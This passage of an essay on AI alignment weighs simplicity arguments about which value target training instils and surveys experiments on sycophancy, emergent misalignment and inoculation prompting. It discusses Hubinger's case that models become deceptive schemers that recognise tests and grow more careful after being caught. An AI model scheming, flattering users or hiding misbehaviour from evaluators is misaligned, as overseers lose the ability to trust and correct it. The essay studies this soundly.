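The objections don't single out pessimists or optimists. How much damage they do depends on how confident a conclusion somebody wants. Suppose one measure of simplicity makes approval a thousand times as likely as goodness, and another reverses the odds. If you are 80% sure that training follows the first, your probability for approval should be

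$$0.8 \times 0.999 + 0.2 \times 0.001 \approx 0.80.$$

If the first measure favoured approval by a billion to one, the answer would still be about 80%. When the measures disagree this sharply, a bigger gap can't make you more confident in the target than you are in the measure that favours it. This calculation assumes that training follows one of the two measures. A measure with no connection to training, such as length in an arbitrary language, should get no weight.

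The objections therefore most weaken arguments that use a large simplicity gap to support near certainty. They weaken Hubinger's claim that deception is the default more than Christiano and colleagues' warning. They would also weaken an optimist's claim that goodness is almost guaranteed more than Wentworth's estimate that his path has about a 10% chance.

In practice, the two sides may need different levels of confidence. A 10% chance of a dangerous value target could be enough to justify precautions, whereas an optimist who wants to do without them has to be very sure that the target is good. Doubt about the simplicity measure is then a bigger problem for the optimist. This is because wrongly skipping precautions does more harm than taking unnecessary ones, and it doesn't make the optimist's simplicity argument any worse than the pessimist's.

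### Arguments that don't need a ranking

Hubinger gives another reason, besides predictable errors in the ratings, to expect one target over another without comparing their descriptions. His argument covers the case where the outcome depends on the path training takes, and it starts from the model whose knowledge of what its developers want has become more detailed than its crude gold-coin detector.

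Training can close this gap by building a pointer to the objective. Hubinger expects that to take many small corrections, because a slightly wrong pointer still lowers the score. Alternatively, training could make the model care about getting gold coins over all time. The model would then have a reason to use everything it knows about the objective, since behaving well now would protect its chance of getting coins later. Hubinger thinks this change is quicker and improves the score immediately.

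The argument compares the number of steps and the improvement from each, so the encoding objection doesn't weaken it. It could easily be wrong for other reasons. A pretrained model might need few corrections if it begins post-training with a good concept of what people want. A single small change might also fail to produce a stable long-term goal. Wheaton reaches the opposite conclusion from Hubinger in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* by examining four properties that deceptive alignment requires, including goal-directed behaviour.

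Direct evidence of behaviour doesn't depend on a simplicity ranking either. Hubinger describes an agent that learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game level because the coin was always there in training. Researchers fixed this by putting the coin elsewhere in just a couple of percent of the training levels, without having to decide whether "get the coin" was simpler than "go right".

We learn less from a model's behaviour if the model can recognise a test. Hubinger recommends testing models by giving them apparent opportunities to misbehave, and expects this to catch some early schemers. But he thinks more capable models will learn to recognise these tests, and that retraining a model after catching it may only teach it to be more careful.

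If the simplicity question is ill-posed, that isn't evidence that models are safe or dangerous. Suppose somebody gave approval a 30% chance, then moved to 90% because of a pessimist's simplicity argument. If the argument fails, they should go back to 30%, unless they have learned something else since. Somebody who went from 30% to 5% because of an optimist's simplicity argument should go back to 30% too.

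## Can the question be replaced by one that experiments can answer?

Instead of asking which target is simplest, someone who wants to forecast a model's behaviour could ask two other questions. For a given model, dataset and training method, how often does the trained model's behaviour match each target on cases where the targets disagree? And are those proportions stable when incidental choices change, such as the random seed, which fixes details like the order of the training examples?

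Experiments can answer the replacement question without a reference machine. The answer need not be a single target, since "60% goodness, 40% approval" is also valid. The targets can overlap, as long as they call for different answers to some prompts.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, answered a question of this kind for toy agents. They trained small networks to reach an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. The reward didn't show whether the colour or the shape mattered. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first. They gave each object a score, so that the difference between two scores set the odds of the agent choosing one over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about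 90% of the rest.

The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations training had not covered. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents trained on one object and then another kept some of their preference for the first. When the two objects shared a feature, swapping the training order could change the final preferences considerably.

An older experiment gave a different ranking. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), researchers trained image classifiers on data in which several cues all gave the right label, then checked which cue the networks had used. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) summarises it, the networks relied on colour over scale, scale over shape, and shape over orientation, whatever the architecture or training algorithm. Colour was also the simplest cue, in that a network needed the fewest parameters to memorise its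 labels. This result strongly supports simplicity arguments, but in the maze agents shape tended to rank above colour. A ranking can apparently hold across architectures and training algorithms on one task and still not carry over to another.

### How far does a bad habit spread?

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the closest evidence from language models. They asked how often a model that learns a behaviour on one topic shows it on another. For example, training data made up of dangerous medical advice fit both "give dangerous medical advice" and "give dangerous advice", but only the second rule calls for dangerous advice when a user asks how to rewire a lamp.

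The researchers used five open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. For unsafe behaviour, they trained models on medical advice or extreme sports and also tested them on cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained models to agree with false beliefs about law or medicine and also tested them on finance, security and sport. They varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by a factor of up to a million, so some models barely picked up the behaviour while others showed it nearly all the time. Another language model judged the answers.

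For each pair of topics, the results lay close to a straight line once the researchers had converted the percentages to *probits*. The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. The line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new topic}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained topic}}),$$

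where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, α sets the height of the line and β is its slope. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50%, 84% or 98% of questions on the trained topic would then give them to about 31%, 50% or 70% of questions on the new one.

For each of the 14 pairs of topics in the main comparison, a single line fitted all five models well, with an R² of at least .9. Predictions were less accurate for a model left out of the fit. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² was .67 for unsafe behaviour and .94 for sycophancy. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe behaviour, the prediction was worse than using the fifth model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. The slope from extreme sports to medicine was only .16 for OLMo-3-7B, but ranged from .39 to .66 for the other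 models. So a developer can use the line to predict whether an unwanted behaviour will spread a little or a lot, but not to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 25%.

Several ordinary training choices hardly changed the slope. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, changing the weight decay moved it by at most .13, as did replacing full training with a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to a network whose original weights stay fixed. These choices mostly moved a model along the line, so if the bad habit spread less, the model had also learned it less well on the original topic.

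Changing which layers were trained had a larger effect. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of Qwen2.5-14B, the slope for unsafe behaviour was lower than with full training for all ten pairs of topics, by a median of .28. They also compared runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three and were about equally unsafe on the trained topic. Where both gave unsafe answers at least half the time, training the last layers led to fewer unsafe answers on the new topic in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Across all comparisons, including models that had learned very little, the median difference was about 2 points.

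"Give dangerous advice" is equally long in Python whichever layers a developer trains, so its length in a fixed programming language can't explain this result. A measure that counted only adjustable parameters might explain it, but nobody has used one to predict it. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why depth matters. Steering a model towards unsafe answers worked best in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

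Sycophancy spread almost fully whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. A model that agreed with users' false beliefs about law did so about as often when the subject was money. The researchers suggest that sycophancy generalises more easily. The topics may also have been more alike, since users give their name and state a false belief in the published training examples for both law and medicine. A model could learn to respond to that format on any topic, and Li and colleagues had already found that misbehaviour spreads further to prompts that resemble the training data.

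These results show that researchers can predict how far some behaviours will spread, and that the answer can depend on where in the network the learning takes place. They don't show whether the answer would change with a different seed or optimiser, because every run used the same seed and AdamW.

### The same answers under a different prompt

A small change to the training prompts can also alter what a model learns from the same answers. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with all the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. Adding the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, with the same answers, produced a model that replied in English, often in capitals, when tested without that sentence. With a sentence about always using capitals instead, the model learned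 to speak Spanish but almost never used capitals.

The technique also works on more worrying behavior. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training a model to write insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A similar prompt that described writing code but didn't mention flaws did not have this effect.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran an experiment closer to the choice between goodness and approval. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user had always proposed the right answer. The training replies praised the user and confirmed the answer, so "agree with the user" and "agree with correct answers" fitted the training data equally well. After ordinary training, the model often confirmed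 wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. An irrelevant instruction to answer in English also did poorly.

These experiments undermine the idea that each dataset has one simplest target, if a dataset is just a set of answers for the model to imitate. When trained on the same answers, GPT-4.1 learned mainly to write in Spanish or mainly to write in capitals, depending on a sentence that didn't make either habit harder to describe.

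A defender can fairly reply that prompts are part of the dataset too. Once the prompt asks for Spanish, a model that follows instructions only has to learn to write in capital letters. Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the added sentence makes the Spanish less surprising, so fitting the data requires less change to the model's general behaviour. On this account, what the model learns depends on what it would have done before training, not on whether "speak Spanish" is a simple rule.

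Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Before training, they measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour. Stronger prompts generally worked better for inoculation, with correlations between .57 and .90 in four of the five cases tested. The method failed in the fifth case, where none of the prompts brought out the behaviour. And some prompts that caused similar amounts of sycophancy before training had very different effects during it. Still, researchers can make this measurement in advance, and it helps predict what a model will learn without ranking targets by length.

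Inoculation can leave a model with a mixture of behaviours. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* that prompts are more likely to do this when they produce internal activations like those from the original inoculation prompt, and that similar wording only partly predicts the effect.

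Both 2025 papers on inoculation studied only supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning study in which a model told that cheating was acceptable still learned to cheat, but the cheating did not spread into broader misbehaviour. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning, and a finding that part of the effect may come from using any fixed prompt in training. Anthropic has still used the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

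### A test of the three targets

None of these experiments compared goodness, approval and persona directly. A test could start by fine-tuning a base model only on prompts where the three targets agree, such as requests to fix a spreadsheet formula. The training set would include an answer only if careful experts judged it good for the user, ordinary raters preferred it, and it fit a written description of the assistant.

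The researchers would then need three sets of test prompts, one for each pair of targets. In each set, the two targets would imply different answers, and the third would be consistent with either.

| Targets divided | Test prompt | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness and approval | A bakery owner asks what is great about a plan that omits the rent | Mention the rent, or only praise the plan |
| Approval and persona | A user asks how long to boil an egg | Chat and joke, which raters like, or be brief and dry, as the character is |
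| Goodness and persona | A student asks for a finished essay | Coach the student, or write the essay as the obliging character would |

The description of the assistant must allow both answers to the bakery prompt, and raters must be evenly split on the essay prompt. Finding enough prompts like these may be the hardest part of the experiment.

Suppose the trained model chooses the good answer over the approved one 70% of the time, and the approved answer over the in-character one 40% of the time. If a single set of scores explains these choices, as it roughly did for Brown and Young's agents, you can multiply the odds to predict the third comparison:

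$$\frac{70}{30} \times \frac{40}{60} = \frac{14}{9}.$$

The model should therefore choose the good answer over the in-character one about 61% of the time. If it does, its behaviour can be described by shares of roughly 48% for goodness, 21% for approval and 31% for persona. If it chooses the good answer only 20% of the time, no single set of shares describes the model, and the researchers would have to report each comparison separately.

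The shares also depend on how much is at stake in the test prompts. A model might mention a missing £3,000 a month for rent but not a missing £20 for napkins. The researchers should choose prompts with a range of stakes before training, so that they can't adjust the test to favour one target.

They would then repeat the whole experiment while changing one thing at a time. The table shows two invented outcomes, with the shares for goodness, approval and persona in that order.

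| Training run | Stable outcome | Unstable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 / 21 / 31 | 48 / 21 / 31 |
| Last layers only | 45 / 23 / 32 | 22 / 49 / 29 |
| Different optimiser | 50 / 20 / 30 | 36 / 18 / 46 |
| New fine-tuning seed | 47 / 22 / 31 | 30 / 45 / 25 |
| New pretraining seed | 46 / 22 / 32 | 25 / 30 / 45 |

Seeds have two rows because both stages of training involve chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that changing only the fine-tuning seed could move a small Llama model's harmfulness score from .73 to .82 in the most extreme case.

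The pretraining seed may matter much more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 tiny language models on statements about the relative positions of cities. The models differed only in their seeds and ended pretraining with very similar losses. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On problems that combined the two groups, the models' accuracy ranged from .07 to .50. Most models had done well on the kind of problem they were trained on, so that performance did little to predict how they would do on the combined problems. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had a much smaller effect.

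Large models may vary less from seed to seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. They compared the models' text predictions, though, not anything like value targets. Pretraining a large model many times would be very expensive, so researchers would probably have to start with small open models that have already been trained with several different seeds.

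### What would bring "simplest" back?

A stable division would make forecasts possible, but it wouldn't show that simplicity was the reason. To test that, researchers need to measure simplicity before the main experiment. They could borrow the approach of *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* and find how little of a network each target needs. For example, they could train copies of the base model on a separate set of dividing prompts, with answers that fit one target at a time, and find the smallest adapter that gets 95% of new cases right. (They could also use the local learning coefficient, provided that the data included dividing prompts.)

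Suppose approval needs an adapter with 500 adjustable numbers, persona needs 2,000 and goodness needs 8,000. By the simplicity argument, approval should have the largest share after training on the shared answers, and goodness the smallest. A random guess at the order would be right one time in six. If the adapter sizes predicted the right order for eight of ten unrelated base models, luck would be a very poor explanation, since guessing would do that well only about once in 50,000 attempts.

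The order of the adapter sizes would also have to vary between base models. If approval always needed the smallest adapter and always had the largest share, something else about approval could explain its share. But if goodness had the largest share in the models where it needed the smallest adapter, the case for simplicity as the explanation would be much stronger. This result and stable shares would together justify asking which target is simplest, at least for models like those in the test.

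Two results would count heavily against it. One is the unstable outcome in the table. If a new fine-tuning seed can move approval from last place to first, this model, dataset and training method don't consistently favour any one target, and a forecaster can at most give a probability for each outcome. The other is a stable division that no measure of simplicity taken in advance predicts. Forecasters could then use the measured shares without referring to simplicity.

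The shares might also stay the same across seeds but depend on which layers the developers train. The question of which target is simplest could then still have an answer for each choice of layers, which a developer might make deliberately, whereas the choice of seed is arbitrary. The results of Mukherjee and colleagues make this mixed result plausible for unsafe behaviour, but sycophancy might be stable across layers too.

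### Limits of the replacement

The answer applies only to the conditions tested, so the test would need to include prompts that resemble the training data. Even then, the results might not hold if the prompts were reworded. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models' answers change when the prompt gives them a different age, income or attitude to risk. Patterns learned from one set of questions sometimes predicted answers to new questions, but usually added little when the researchers applied them to other models. After they reworded the prompts, refitting the pattern worked better than rescaling the old one in all six model pairs tested.

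Each share also depends on how the answers are graded. When Mukherjee and colleagues graded the same medical and home-repair answers by a different standard, the proportion of unsafe answers fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The straight-line relationship and the effect of training different layers still held. Comparisons between training runs may therefore be more reliable than any single percentage.

The results may not carry over to more capable models either. If those models recognise the test, as Hubinger expects capable schemers to, repeating it with more seeds won't solve this problem.

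The test also can't distinguish between targets that lead to the same answer on every prompt. The researchers need someone to decide which answers are good, perhaps a panel of careful experts. A model that aims at goodness and one that aims at the panel's approval will then score the same wherever the panel is right. Where the panel is wrong, the model that aims at goodness will score lower on goodness.
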